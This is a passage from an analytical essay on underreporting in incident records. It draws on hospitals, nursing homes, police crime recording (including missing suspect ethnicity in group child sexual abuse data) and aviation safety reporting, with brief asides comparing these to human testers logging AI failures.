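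HHS OIG thinks confusion about the rules was a likely cause. One hospital did not report a gut infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers determined it had developed more than three days after admission. Some hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and HHS OIG counted those events as unreported. The sample is tiny. Mistakes about the rules are plausible, but the mistake about the infection also meant that it did not count against the hospital, so confusion and self-interest are hard to separate.

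Nursing homes offer a better test, because staff are unlikely to mistake a broken hip for a side effect. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) compared hospital records from 2011 to 2017 with what 13,179 nursing homes reported to the government. The homes had reported 60.0% of falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury, and 67.7% of serious pressure ulcers. The study counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the homes very probably knew about the injuries. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found a similar gap, with 43% of major-injury falls unreported.

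Nursing homes have a reason to keep these numbers low, since the government uses them for its public star ratings. Among homes that reported fewer than half of their major falls, the published fall rate averaged 2.63% of long-stay residents, compared with 3.71% among homes that reported more than 80%. Yet residents of the two groups of homes went to hospital after falls at almost the same rate, 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents respectively. Families comparing the ratings would have thought that the homes that reported the smallest share of their falls were the safest.

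This is consistent with homes hiding bad news, but careless paperwork would inflate their ratings just as much. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers. A home that was only protecting its image would presumably hide both.

### Whether it matters whose harm it is

The gaps described so far depend on the type of event. *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations*, by Schulson, Novack and colleagues, examines whether they also depend on the patient. It compares two ways of finding harm across 141,877 stays at one American teaching hospital between 2014 and 2018.

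Staff could use an online system to report anything from a fall to disrespectful treatment. Software also searched the electronic medical records for signs of trouble, such as very low blood sugar in a patient on insulin, or a dose of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Some signs counted only in combination, such as an extreme clotting-test result in a patient taking heparin, a blood thinner. A nurse checked 237 intensive-care admissions by hand and found that the software had missed none of the harm it was designed to detect, and that 93% of its alerts were correct. But it can't detect near misses, rudeness or bad communication, which leave no clear trace in the data.

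The table shows how often each group had an event compared with White patients or, in the last row, with patients who preferred to speak English. The researchers adjusted for age, illness, length of stay and other differences.

| Patients | Rate ratio in staff reports | Rate ratio in automated detection |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No significant difference | 1.11 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.06 (not significant) |
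| Asian | 0.87 | No significant difference |
| Limited English | 0.89 | No significant difference |

The software found 11% more events among Black patients than among White patients, but staff did not file significantly more reports about them. The Latino-to-White ratio was 0.90 in staff reports and 1.06 in the automated count. If the automated ratio was correct, staff reported harm to Latino patients about 85% as often as harm to White patients (0.90 ÷ 1.06). This estimate is very rough, because the data are compatible with an automated ratio anywhere from 0.93 to 1.20.

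The two methods also detect different events. Black patients may have had more of the infections and drug reactions that the software finds, without having more of the falls and mix-ups that staff report. Schulson and colleagues think this explanation is less likely. Earlier research found more birth complications among minority patients, and people who speak little English probably suffer more from bad communication, so staff should have filed more reports about these groups, not fewer. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from other hospitals.

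Other studies of race have no independent count of harm. *Race Differences in Reported Harmful Patient Safety Events* (Thomas et al., 2020) examined 5,038 reports of harm from a ten-hospital system around Washington, DC. White patients had a larger share of the reports than expected, and patients who were neither Black nor White had a smaller share. White patients may have suffered more harm, or staff may have been more likely to report it when the patient was White.

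*Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* (Quayson, Alston and Fabbri, 2023) found few racial or ethnic differences in 2,405 reports about obstetric and gynecological patients at one hospital. Asian patients made up 5.5% of patients but 4.3% of the reports were about them. Black patients made up 14.5% of patients and were the subject of 13.3% of the reports, a gap that could be due to chance.

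These results are less reassuring than they look, because a group that suffers more harm should account for a larger share of reports than of patients. Quayson and colleagues cite research in which Black mothers had two to three times White mothers' risk of severe complications. If Black patients at this hospital had twice everyone else's rate of reportable events, they would have accounted for about 25% of the events, nearly double their share of the reports. Nobody measured the true rate there, so the reports could be complete or missing half of the harm to Black patients.

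The nursing home data also show no consistent link between race and reporting. Black people made up 8.0% of residents in homes that reported most of their falls, and 16.3% in homes that reported few. For pressure ulcers, the share was higher in homes that reported most of them, at 20.2% compared with 16.5%.

Staff may also be biased about the people they report. *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems* (Burton, Flores and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 401 reports of disruptive behavior by physicians at Stanford. Women were the subject of 22% of all reports but 26% of those about rude or inappropriate communication. The researchers suspect bias, but they could not test for it without a separate record of how the physicians behaved.

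None of these studies measured fear of a sensitive topic. Low blood sugar is no more controversial in a Latino patient than in a White one. Staff may fail to report it because they give some patients less attention, or because a patient can't explain in English that something feels wrong. Fear of a topic would keep staff from reporting discrimination itself, for instance when a nurse sees a colleague refuse to call an interpreter. The hospital that Schulson and colleagues studied had a reporting category for respect and dignity, but the software could not count such events, so there is no way to tell what share staff reported.

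AI testers could have either problem. One tester might overlook a transcription tool's mistakes with a particular accent because nobody on the team has it. Another might notice the mistakes but log them as "audio quality" to avoid an argument about discrimination. More varied test recordings would help the first tester but wouldn't make the second more willing to record the mistakes accurately.

### Why better-led teams recorded more errors

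*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that the hospital teams that rated their nurse managers most highly had the highest rates of medication errors. Amy Edmondson had expected teams with good leaders to make fewer mistakes.

The study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Staff rated their unit and its leaders in a survey. Another researcher, who had not seen the survey or the error rates, observed each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

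Units where nurses rated their manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson's explanation was that well-led teams were more willing to report their errors, and did not necessarily make more. The observer's ranking supported this explanation, closely matching the error rates for all but one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who had made a mistake in one of the stricter units as saying, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

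More support came from comparing the errors by how they were found. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that they also found in the charts. If well-led teams had really made more mistakes, the correlation should have been about as strong for the errors found in the charts.

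With only eight units, however, chance could easily produce a gap like the one between 0.79 and 0.31. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated at 0.55 with the error rates, which was not significant either. Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her later work on psychological safety builds on this study.

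Even so, the study shows how a low count can mislead. If one ward makes 20 errors and records 80% of them, and another makes 40 and records 25%, the records will show 16 errors in the safer ward and 10 in the more dangerous one. A hospital that punished the ward with the higher count would punish the safer ward and give both a reason to record less. A regulator could make the same mistake if it assumed that, of two AI developers, the one with more logged failures had the worse model.

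### Estimating the harm that nobody recorded

Even two incomplete records can give an estimate of the total, if they cover the same kind of event and investigators can tell which entries match. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later see how many of the next catch have marks. With n₁ events in one record, n₂ in another and m in both, the estimated total N is

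N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a hospital has 60 staff reports and 100 automated detections, and 30 events appear in both. Staff reported 30 of the 100 events that the software found, which suggests that they report 30% of all events. If 60 reports are 30% of the total, the total is 200. The two records contain 130 different events, so about 70 appear in neither.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, estimated the number of kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital. Over six months, a review of medical records found 445 cases. Health workers had reported 36 to the national drug safety database, and 27 cases were in both sources. The estimated total is 445 × 36 / 27, or about 593, so health workers had reported only 6.1% of cases, although French law requires them to report such reactions.

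Health workers also reported a smaller share of the injuries that began inside the hospital (3.0%) than of those that began outside it (10.5%). This is what you would expect if staff were reluctant to report harm that their own hospital had caused. But the injuries that began inside were milder, with 13% reaching the most severe grade, compared with 31% of those that began outside. Staff may just have thought them less worth reporting.

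The formula assumes that an event in one record is no more or less likely to be in the other. Severe cases can break this assumption because they are easier to find in a chart and also seem more worth reporting. In the French study, 53% of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of the unreported ones. When the same events are more likely to be in both records, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If the overlap in the invented example were 40 instead of 30, the estimate would fall from 200 to 150. The estimate can also be too high if staff don't report events they know the software will catch. In the example, that might shrink the overlap to 20, which would raise the estimate to 300.

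Events that neither record can capture are a worse problem because the counts give no sign of them. Suppose the hospital also had 100 events that the software could not detect and staff never reported. The counts would still be 60, 100 and 30, and the estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 300, so staff would have reported 20% of the harm, not 30%. More generally, if a share b of all events cannot appear in either record, and the records are independent for the rest, the estimate is (1 − b) times the true total.

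A second record therefore helps most when the people who make it have a different idea of what counts as harm. If nurses and reviewers both regard a complication as normal, neither will count it. HHS OIG's physicians avoided some of this problem by using a broader definition than many hospitals did, but they could only find harm that somebody had written in the chart. If staff also rarely reported harm they left out of the chart, the true capture rate in 2012 was below 14%.

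## Police: offences and details left out of the record

Most crimes come to police attention because somebody reports them, so an investigator can check whether the original call led to a crime record. Hospital staff often failed to report harm because they did not think of it as harm. That explanation applies less to police officers, because national rules tell them what to record. Even so, in 2013 forces in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes that people reported to them. They also left important details out of many of the records they did make.

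### Checking records against the original calls

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), the official police inspectorate, inspected all 43 forces for its report *Crime-recording* (2014). Its auditors listened to calls and read incident logs, decided whether each report should have led to a crime record, then looked for that record. The rules require a record if a crime more likely than not happened and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. The auditors therefore only had to judge whether officers had followed the rules with the information they had, not establish what had really happened.

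They reviewed 10,267 reports in all. The national estimate is based on 6,880 crimes that police should have recorded, weighted to reflect the mix of crimes and the size of each force. Police had recorded 81% of them, plus or minus two percentage points, which implies that more than 800,000 reported crimes a year went unrecorded.

| Type of crime | Share of reported crimes that police recorded |
|---|---|
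| Burglary | 89% |
| Criminal damage | 86% |
| Sexual offences | 74% |
| Violence | 67% |
| All crime except fraud | 81% |

If the public had reported equal numbers of burglaries and violent crimes, the official figures would have shown about 25% fewer violent crimes.

The share of crimes recorded also depended on how the report reached the police. Staff at crime-recording centres, who enter crimes all day, recorded 98% of the crimes reported directly to them. The share fell to 81% when a call-handler logged an incident first and an officer usually decided later whether it was a crime. It was 55% for reports held on separate computer systems, many of them in specialist units. In one of these reports, a child had told a teacher that his father had hit him. The father had convictions for violence, but the police could not find the family, left the case to social services and never recorded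 a crime. The centres mostly handled less serious crimes, so forces would probably not reach 98% by sending everything through them.

Mislabelling was a much smaller problem than decisions not to record a crime at all. Police had classified 96% of the recorded crimes correctly.

Police also wrongly cancelled some crimes they had recorded. Officers may cancel a record if, for instance, new and verifiable information shows that no crime took place. HMIC checked 3,246 cancelled records of rape, robbery and violence and found that 664 (20%) had been wrongly cancelled, including 220 of the 1,077 rape records. In one case, a 13-year-old girl reported that an 18-year-old had raped her, and officers investigated thoroughly but found no proof. They cancelled the record, apparently because they did not believe her, although a lack of proof does not show that no crime took place.

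Officers were wrong in a slightly larger share of the robbery cancellations sampled (23%) than of the rape cancellations (20%). But they cancelled 7.3% of recorded rapes, compared with 3.1% of all recorded crimes. If the sampled cancellations were typical, wrong ones removed about 1.5% of recorded rapes. Police left out more rapes by never recording them, as they had made no crime record for 37 of the 316 reports of rape that the auditors examined (12%).

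### Why officers left crimes out

HMIC examined the causes of 1,159 errors in which police had logged an incident but not a crime. It attributed about half to inadequate supervision and 21% to poor knowledge of the rules. Most of the rest involved victims or officers who had disengaged, for example by missing appointments or not returning calls. This group also included cases in which police had wrongly disbelieved the victim, which made up about 7% of all the errors.

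Ignorance of the recording rules was common. One woman called the police at night because someone was trying her patio door and scraping at the lock. Officers told her this was only a suspicious act because they could not know what the person intended, but they should have recorded an attempted burglary. In 34 of the 43 forces, frontline staff had received no basic training in recording crime, though they needed to know only about six pages of the 410-page rulebook.

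The largest category, "inadequate supervision", identifies who should have caught an error but not why the first officer made it. In 19% of cases, nobody had written down a reason for not recording the crime. A careless officer and one who wanted to please a commander would look the same in these files, so the breakdown does not rule out pressure to keep recorded crime low.

### Pressure to keep the numbers low

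The inspectors looked for such pressure directly. They wrote to 20 people who had told a parliamentary committee that managers were distorting the figures, but the few who responded offered no firm evidence. More than 17,000 officers and staff answered an online survey. In the group whose answers HMIC analyzed, about a fifth said that in the previous six months they had been pressured not to record a crime. The survey was voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer it.

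The better evidence came from inside particular forces. In one, an assistant chief constable told all staff by email that the numbers for crimes such as burglary and robbery were too high, and that they should investigate reports before recording them. Some officers took this to mean that they could record only what they thought necessary. In another force, managers and supervisors competed over targets for reducing crime, and officers began to disbelieve victims. Neither force had to order anyone to falsify a record. In the first, investigating before recording gave officers time to find a reason not to record the crime.

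John Eterno, a retired police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman have described similar behavior in New York. They studied CompStat, a system the city's police introduced in 1994 in which chiefs question local commanders about their crime figures. In their 2008 survey of retired senior officers, more than 100 said that pressure to reduce crime had led to unethical changes to reports. Some described looking up stolen goods on eBay to find a lower price, which could let a serious theft be recorded as a minor one. Others said commanders had visited victims to talk them out of making a complaint.

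These memories can't show how many reports officers changed, and crime in New York did fall. Another criminologist, Franklin Zimring, compared police figures with separate sources, such as the health department's count of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, which had also fallen steeply. Manipulation probably made the fall in crime look larger than it was.

### What repeated inspection achieved

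Police recording of crime in England and Wales has improved twice when outsiders checked it, and got worse in between, when the checks stopped. Before 1999, police recorded only 50% to 60% of the comparable crimes that victims told a national household survey they had reported. The government introduced a national recording standard in 2002, and outside auditors checked the records from 2003 to 2007. The share had passed 90% by 2004. After the audits ended, it fell to about 70% by 2012/13.

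Either the new standard or the audits could have caused the rise. The later fall is better evidence that the audits had an effect, because the rules stayed largely the same after the audits ended. But HMIC also blames performance targets for the fall, and it is hard to tell how much damage the targets would have done if the audits had continued.

Inspectors have returned regularly since 2014. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), they estimated that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 92.4% by the end of the 2021–22 inspection program. All nine forces that the regulator spoke to said the inspections had helped. They also described better training, more committed leaders and specialist recording units, so the inspections may have worked mainly by persuading forces to make these changes.

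Officers once had a reason to keep the crime count low, but the inspections gave some of them a reason to raise it. Some forces began to record doubtful crimes in case an inspector marked the force down for leaving them out, and the inspectorate told the Office for Statistics Regulation that several forces were recording too many crimes.

Auditors who go back to the original reports also can't find a report that nobody wrote down. An inspector happened to be standing at a police station's front counter when a woman came in to report the theft of her phone, her handbag and £40. The clerk wrongly told her that the police would not record a crime unless she could give the phone's serial number. If the inspector had not been there, the audit would have missed the case. Similarly, an outside auditor could look for unlogged failures by reading a sample of an AI developer's saved test conversations,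 but would miss any conversation that a tester had deleted.

### A missing detail: the ethnicity of suspects

The accuracy figures measure whether a crime is in the record, not whether officers filled in every field. Officers often left the ethnicity field blank for people suspected of group-based child sexual abuse.

The subject is very politically sensitive in Britain because of what the press calls grooming gangs, groups of men who manipulate and coerce children into sex. An official inquiry estimated in 2014 that men had sexually exploited 1,400 children in Rotherham over 16 years, and most of the known offenders there were of Pakistani heritage. People have argued ever since about whether Asian men (in British statistics, mostly men of South Asian heritage) commit a disproportionate share of these crimes nationally. One side may see racism if an official records a suspect as Asian, and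 the other may see a cover-up if the official leaves the field blank.

The government asked Louise Casey, a member of the House of Lords who had inspected Rotherham's council, to review the evidence. In her *National Audit on Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, Casey (2025) concluded that officials had "shied away from" the question of ethnicity and that no reliable national answer existed. Police data for 2023 lacked the ethnicity of 4,404 (66%) of the 6,670 suspects in cases of physical sexual abuse involving two or more suspects.

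The table shows how much the missing data could change each group's share. The lowest possible share assumes that none of the suspects with missing data belonged to the group, and the highest assumes that all of them did.

| Ethnicity | Suspects | Share of those known | Lowest possible share of all | Highest possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,884 | 83% | 28.2% | 94.3% |
| Asian | 165 | 7% | 2.5% | 68.5% |
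| Black | 110 | 5% | 1.6% | 67.7% |
| Mixed | 60 | 3% | 0.9% | 66.9% |
| Other | 47 | 2% | 0.7% | 66.7% |

In general, if a share m of the data is missing and a group makes up a share k of the rest, the group's true share lies between

(1 − m) × k and (1 − m) × k + m

The gap between the two limits always equals m, which is 66 percentage points here. Collecting more cases would not narrow the gap if officers kept leaving the same proportion blank.

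The extremes are unlikely, but moderate assumptions also change the answer a lot. If 7% of the suspects with missing data were Asian, like the others, the overall share would be 7%. If 20% of them were Asian, it would be about 16%. The police data give no reason to prefer either assumption. (Casey's text gives the White share of known suspects as 88%, but her counts come to 83%.)

Even complete data would not have settled the argument about grooming gangs, because only 719 of the 4,228 group offences in the dataset (17%) were classed as sexual exploitation. Another 26% took place within families, and many of the rest involved children abusing other children.

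### Fear and other reasons for the blanks

Casey found many organizations that had avoided the subject of ethnicity for fear of appearing racist or raising tensions between communities. Police told her that councils had discouraged them from publicizing convictions, although publicity often encourages other victims to come forward. She read 50 official reviews of child sexual exploitation cases. Only 12 gave information about the offenders' ethnicity, and 5 of those considered whether it had played a part in the crimes. Some reviews used phrases such as "the local community" instead. One council promised to develop training materials for local Pakistani residents, repeated the promise in later plans and dropped it after 18 months.

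This is good evidence that people were afraid to discuss ethnicity. But most of it concerns publicity, council plans and reviews written long after the crimes, so it does not show that fear led police officers to leave a field blank.

The police figures allow a rough test. If officers were mainly afraid of identifying Asian suspects, they should have been much better at recording the ethnicity of victims, which is less controversial. They were somewhat better, but they were also better at recording victims' sex:

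| People in group abuse cases, 2023 | Sex recorded | Ethnicity recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 88% | 47% | 41 points |
| Suspects | 72% | 34% | 38 points |

Police often know little about a suspect they haven't found yet, which would affect both fields. Allowing for that, they seem to have left out victims' ethnicity about as often as suspects'. Fear of accusing members of a minority is therefore unlikely to explain most of the blanks. The comparison could still miss a few forces where such fear was common, or officers who felt awkward asking anyone about ethnicity.

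The way analysts collected the data probably explains more of the blanks. The national figures use self-reported ethnicity, so police can't complete the field for a suspect they haven't spoken to. Analysts also take the data at the end of each quarter, when a case is at most three months old, and don't update it as investigations continue. Casey found that local records became more complete with time.

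Other problems hid whole cases. There is no specific offence of child sexual exploitation, so police add a marker to other sexual offences, and forces interpret that marker differently. No marker exists for exploitation by groups, so analysts have to read through cases to find it. Some forces reportedly have around 100 computer systems, many of which cannot exchange information. Officers waited up to 18 months for access to the national police database, and one force had added nothing to it for over a year. These failings would have made group abuse hard to count even if nobody had been nervous about race.

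Police attitudes to the victims also affected what was recorded. Between 1989 and 1995, police gave almost 4,000 cautions to children aged 10 to 18 for offences relating to prostitution. An officer who saw an exploited girl as an offender would record her offence and might never record the men's. In Rotherham, the youth worker Jayne Senior gave police the names, addresses and car registrations of suspects, and officers told her it wasn't "real intelligence". The National Crime Agency later used the same material in its investigation. Contempt for the girls, fear of a row about race and incompetence could each have produced that response, and Casey does not distinguish between them.

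### Local records with fewer blanks

Some police forces had much better data than the national collection. Greater Manchester Police recorded the ethnicity of all 243 suspects in 35 investigations of group-based exploitation between January 2022 and May 2025. Of the suspects, 131 (54%) were Asian and 85 (35%) were White. The force used officers' judgments of suspects' appearance as well as suspects' own descriptions of their ethnicity, which helps to explain why no entries were blank.

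Casey compares the 54% with an Asian population share of 20.9%, but she took that figure from a census page about the city of Manchester. The share across Greater Manchester is roughly 14%, so Asian men were more over-represented among the suspects than she calculated.

In West Yorkshire, the data contained 1,222 entries for suspects in child sexual exploitation cases from 2020 to 2024. Police had recorded 35% as Asian and had no ethnicity for another 23%, so the true Asian share was between 35% and 58%. Asian people make up 16% of the local population, which means they were over-represented among these suspects whatever the missing ethnicities were. It might not have been possible to establish this if two-thirds of the ethnicities had been missing.

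In Rotherham, nearly two-thirds of 323 suspects in the National Crime Agency's investigation were of Pakistani heritage, compared with 4% of the town's population.

But these figures describe the people police chose to investigate. Greater Manchester set up its specialist team after major cases in towns such as Rochdale and Oldham, and a team that knows one pattern of offending well may find more of it sooner. The three areas also have a history of such cases, so they cannot represent the whole country. Casey does not claim that they do, but she concludes that the local figures, together with many prosecutions elsewhere, justify further investigation.

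She is less careful with another comparison. Among 908 suspects in all kinds of child sexual abuse in Greater Manchester, 16% were recorded as Asian, and she describes the ethnic makeup of this wider group as much closer to that of the local population. But ethnicity was unknown for about a third of them, so the true Asian share could have been between 16% and 49%.

### How each side used the gap

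Because so many suspects' ethnicity was missing from the record, people on both sides could find a number that suited them. Somebody who thought the concern about Asian men was a racist myth could say that 83% of suspects with a known ethnicity were White. Somebody who suspected a cover-up could reply that police knew only 28% of all 1,884 suspects to be White. Casey rightly calls it misleading to leave out the unknowns when there are so many. But the 28% is also misleading if read as an estimate, because it is only a minimum. An AI test log that recorded political slant without noting which side each answer favored would lead to the same kind of argument.

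Earlier estimates of the share of offenders who were Asian varied so widely that people could choose one to suit their argument. A 2013 study of 52 groups of offenders, using data from 31 police forces, put the share at 75%. Research for the Children's Commissioner a year later, using data from 19 forces, put it at 14%. In 2017 the think tank Quilliam claimed 84%, but other researchers rejected its report because it did not explain how it had chosen its cases.

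In a 2020 paper, the Home Office reviewed the research and found the data too poor to compare ethnic groups reliably, but judged that most group offenders were probably White, in line with the general population. Two academics, Ella Cockbain and Waqas Tufail, wrote in *The Guardian* that the paper had debunked a racial myth. Casey could not see how the Home Office had reached its conclusion from the evidence. Even if most offenders are White, another group could be over-represented, since more than 80% of the population is White.

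Critics of the focus on ethnicity have also argued that press coverage distorts the records, and that a television drama about Rochdale encouraged people to report offenders who resembled those on screen. Casey sees such arguments mainly as attempts to dismiss the problem, but her local figures don't rule out this effect. Gabrielle Shaw, of a charity for people abused in childhood, condemned the use of victims' trauma to score political points. Casey agrees that people have exploited the issue to spread hatred, and argues that official evasiveness made this easier.

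Casey asked the government to make police record the ethnicity and nationality of every suspect in cases of child sexual abuse and criminal exploitation. Ministers accepted her recommendations in June 2025. A national inquiry into child sexual abuse had asked for similar data in 2022, and governments had been promising to improve the figures since at least 2013.

Ministers also agreed to a new national inquiry with legal powers. It will spend three years examining how the gangs operated and whether police and councils covered up the gangs' crimes, according to The Week's *Grooming gangs inquiry* (2025). *Is the grooming-gangs crisis even bigger than we thought?* (2026), a column in the magazine spiked, reported that the inquiry covered Birmingham and Wales by October 2026.

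A legal duty to complete the field will not get the information recorded if officers can meet the duty by entering "not stated". West Yorkshire already counts those entries together with blanks. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the field with arrest records and interview notes, much as they compared crime records with the original calls.

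## Aviation: what confidential reporting recovers and what it misses

For 50 years, pilots in the United States have been able to report mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them, and the regulator will often waive the penalty. Nurses and police officers, by contrast, usually report to an employer that may not welcome what they have to say. Pilots' reports now number more than two million, but they can't show how common any kind of mistake is. NASA surveyed pilots to find out, but at first refused to publish their answers.

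### How the reporting system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. In the mid-1970s it ran its own reporting program for about a year, without result. The FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. Since 1976 the FAA has instead paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

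Suppose a pilot lands without clearance from the control tower and sends NASA a written account. Analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read it and may ask for more information. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, they normally did this within 72 hours. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who the pilot was, and NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA. The account then goes into a public database.

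The FAA might still hear about the landing from the tower, so confidentiality alone would not protect the pilot. For that reason the program also limits penalties. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but according to the circular that Rotor & Wing International quotes, it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The case did not involve a crime, an aircraft accident or a lack of competence.
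- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies with the names attached. A pilot who deliberately skipped a checklist to save time can report it in confidence, but gets no waiver of the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way.

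NASA now receives over 10,000 reports a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. But the FAA warns that people should not generally use the reports "to determine distributions or trends". Some aviation workers have never heard of the reporting system, some groups are keener to report than others, and people disagree about what is serious enough to report. Nobody checks most of the accounts. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

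The waiver may also affect which events people report. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their own blame after breaking a rule, though it thinks this is becoming less common. Immunity gives a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude a reason to report that an exhausted pilot who broke no rule doesn't have. ASRS could therefore capture more altitude deviations than cases of fatigue, even if pilots weren't afraid to report either.

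### What pilots still leave out

Airlines also run their own reporting systems, but pilots leave many incidents out of them. Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, asked 86 pilots at one airline about 35 kinds of event. For each kind, the pilots said how many they had experienced in the past year (m) and how many they had reported to the airline (n). The capture rate is n/m, and the unreported share is 1 − n/m.

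Some pilots listed as many as 1,000 small departures from procedure and others listed none, so the researchers calculated each share twice, once without the events that the crew had fully dealt with and once with them.

| Event | Number, without those fully dealt with | Unreported | Unreported, all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 338 | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Time pressure caused by air traffic control | 82 | 96.3% | 99.5% |
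| Time pressure caused by poor organization | 376 | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| Continuing an unstable approach to landing | 32 | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Bad weather in the air | 70 | 81.4% | 97.5% |
| Flying too close to another aircraft | 12 | 25.0% | 73.5% |
| Unruly passengers | 24 | 16.7% | 81.5% |

By the first calculation, the pilots had experienced 338 cases of fatigue, illness or stress and 12 of flying too close to another aircraft, a ratio of 28 to 1. They had reported about 13 of the first kind and 9 of the second, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that an airline that relied on its reports could underestimate the danger of fatigue and overestimate the danger of mid-air collisions.

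Fear of blame does not explain the whole pattern. Pilots left out time pressure caused by air traffic control as often as their own fatigue, although a controller's delay does not reflect badly on the pilot. They most reliably reported events that passengers, cabin crew or controllers would also have noticed. They may have reported these because they expected the airline to find out anyway, or because everyone agrees that they count as incidents.

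Short-haul pilots said their main reason for not filing reports was the airline's complicated reporting software, while long-haul pilots said theirs was negative feedback from their superiors. Both groups also said reports led to no change. Compared with ten years earlier, 47% wrote fewer reports and 3% wrote more.

These figures depend on pilots' memories of a whole year, and some are based on very few events. For instance, pilots had reported neither of their two landings with less than 30 minutes of fuel left.

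Another survey, conducted online, asked 93 pilots from eight countries about 33 imagined incidents. They said they would report errors caused by their surroundings far more readily than errors caused by their own shortcomings, such as a lack of skill. The difference (d) was 2.29 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Risk mattered even more, with a difference of 3.54 between high-risk and low-risk events. By contrast, American hospital staff had reported serious and temporary harm at almost the same rates. The hospital figures describe what staff did, but the pilots were predicting their own behavior, and most would probably like to think they would report a serious danger.

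*Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* surveyed 270 pilots about "just culture", the policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still disciplining unacceptable behavior. It found that 54% lacked confidence in their employer's version of the policy and therefore reported selectively or not at all. Their main reason was fear of reprisals from the employer. Because the 54% is a share of pilots, it does not show what share of incidents went unreported. A waiver like the FAA's would not have removed this fear, because it does not stop an airline from disciplining its own staff.

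Confidentiality within an airline may still help pilots disclose more. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports filed by pilots at a European airline since 2002 and analyzed 1,744 of them in detail. Pilots had filed 60% of these confidentially. The confidential reports mentioned an average of 1.76 underlying causes, such as distraction or fatigue, compared with 1.22 in the others (d = 0.51). Pilots were also more likely to report confidentially when they described breaking a rule that people at the airline routinely broke. But pilots chose how to report, so those with more to explain may have preferred to do so confidentially.

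Errors of judgment accounted for only 152 of the 1,744 reports (9%), and the researchers suspect that pilots under-report them. They cite Haslbeck and colleagues in support, but their example, landing with too little fuel, rests on the two events mentioned above. They acknowledge that the reports can't show how many such errors went unreported. Pilots might make fewer errors of judgment than other errors, or might not recognize a bad decision that turned out well.

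### A survey to count what pilots had seen

NASA tried to fill this gap with a telephone survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Interviewers called a random sample of pilots instead of waiting for them to come forward, and asked how often certain events had happened to them, usually in the previous 60 days. Between April 2001 and December 2004, they spoke to about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 general aviation pilots, who mostly fly private or business aircraft. About 80% of the pilots they approached took part.

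The interviewers also asked how much each pilot had flown. If the pilots in the sample made m flights and reported d events, the estimated rate is

R = d / m

Multiplying R by the number of flights in the country gives an estimated total to compare with official records. In December 2002 the survey team estimated that airliners landed without clearance about 909 times a year. ASRS had recorded 530 such landings in the latest year. If both figures were right and each report described a different landing, ASRS was recording 58% of these landings.

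The FAA did not trust the survey's figures. NASA and the FAA agreed in August 2003 to hold back the results until working groups from government and industry had reviewed them, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). The groups met twice and could not agree on whether the data were valid. According to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the groups never saw the raw data. The survey team held no more meetings but kept to the agreement, and so released no results.

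### NASA's refusal to publish

The Associated Press spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act. In its final refusal, NASA argued that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the companies whose pilots had taken part. The AP's October 2007 story, which appears on CBS News as *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*, cited one unnamed person familiar with the results. According to that person, bird strikes, midair near collisions and runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway without permission) were at least twice as common in the pilots' answers as in the government's other records.

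NASA also argued that it had to protect the pilots' anonymity. The survey data did not contain their names, but NASA worried that someone could identify pilots or airlines from the answers. Being identified was a greater risk for these pilots than for those who reported to ASRS, because the survey did not offer immunity. Yet the survey team had earlier assured an advisory committee that neither information requests nor lawsuits would put confidentiality at risk.

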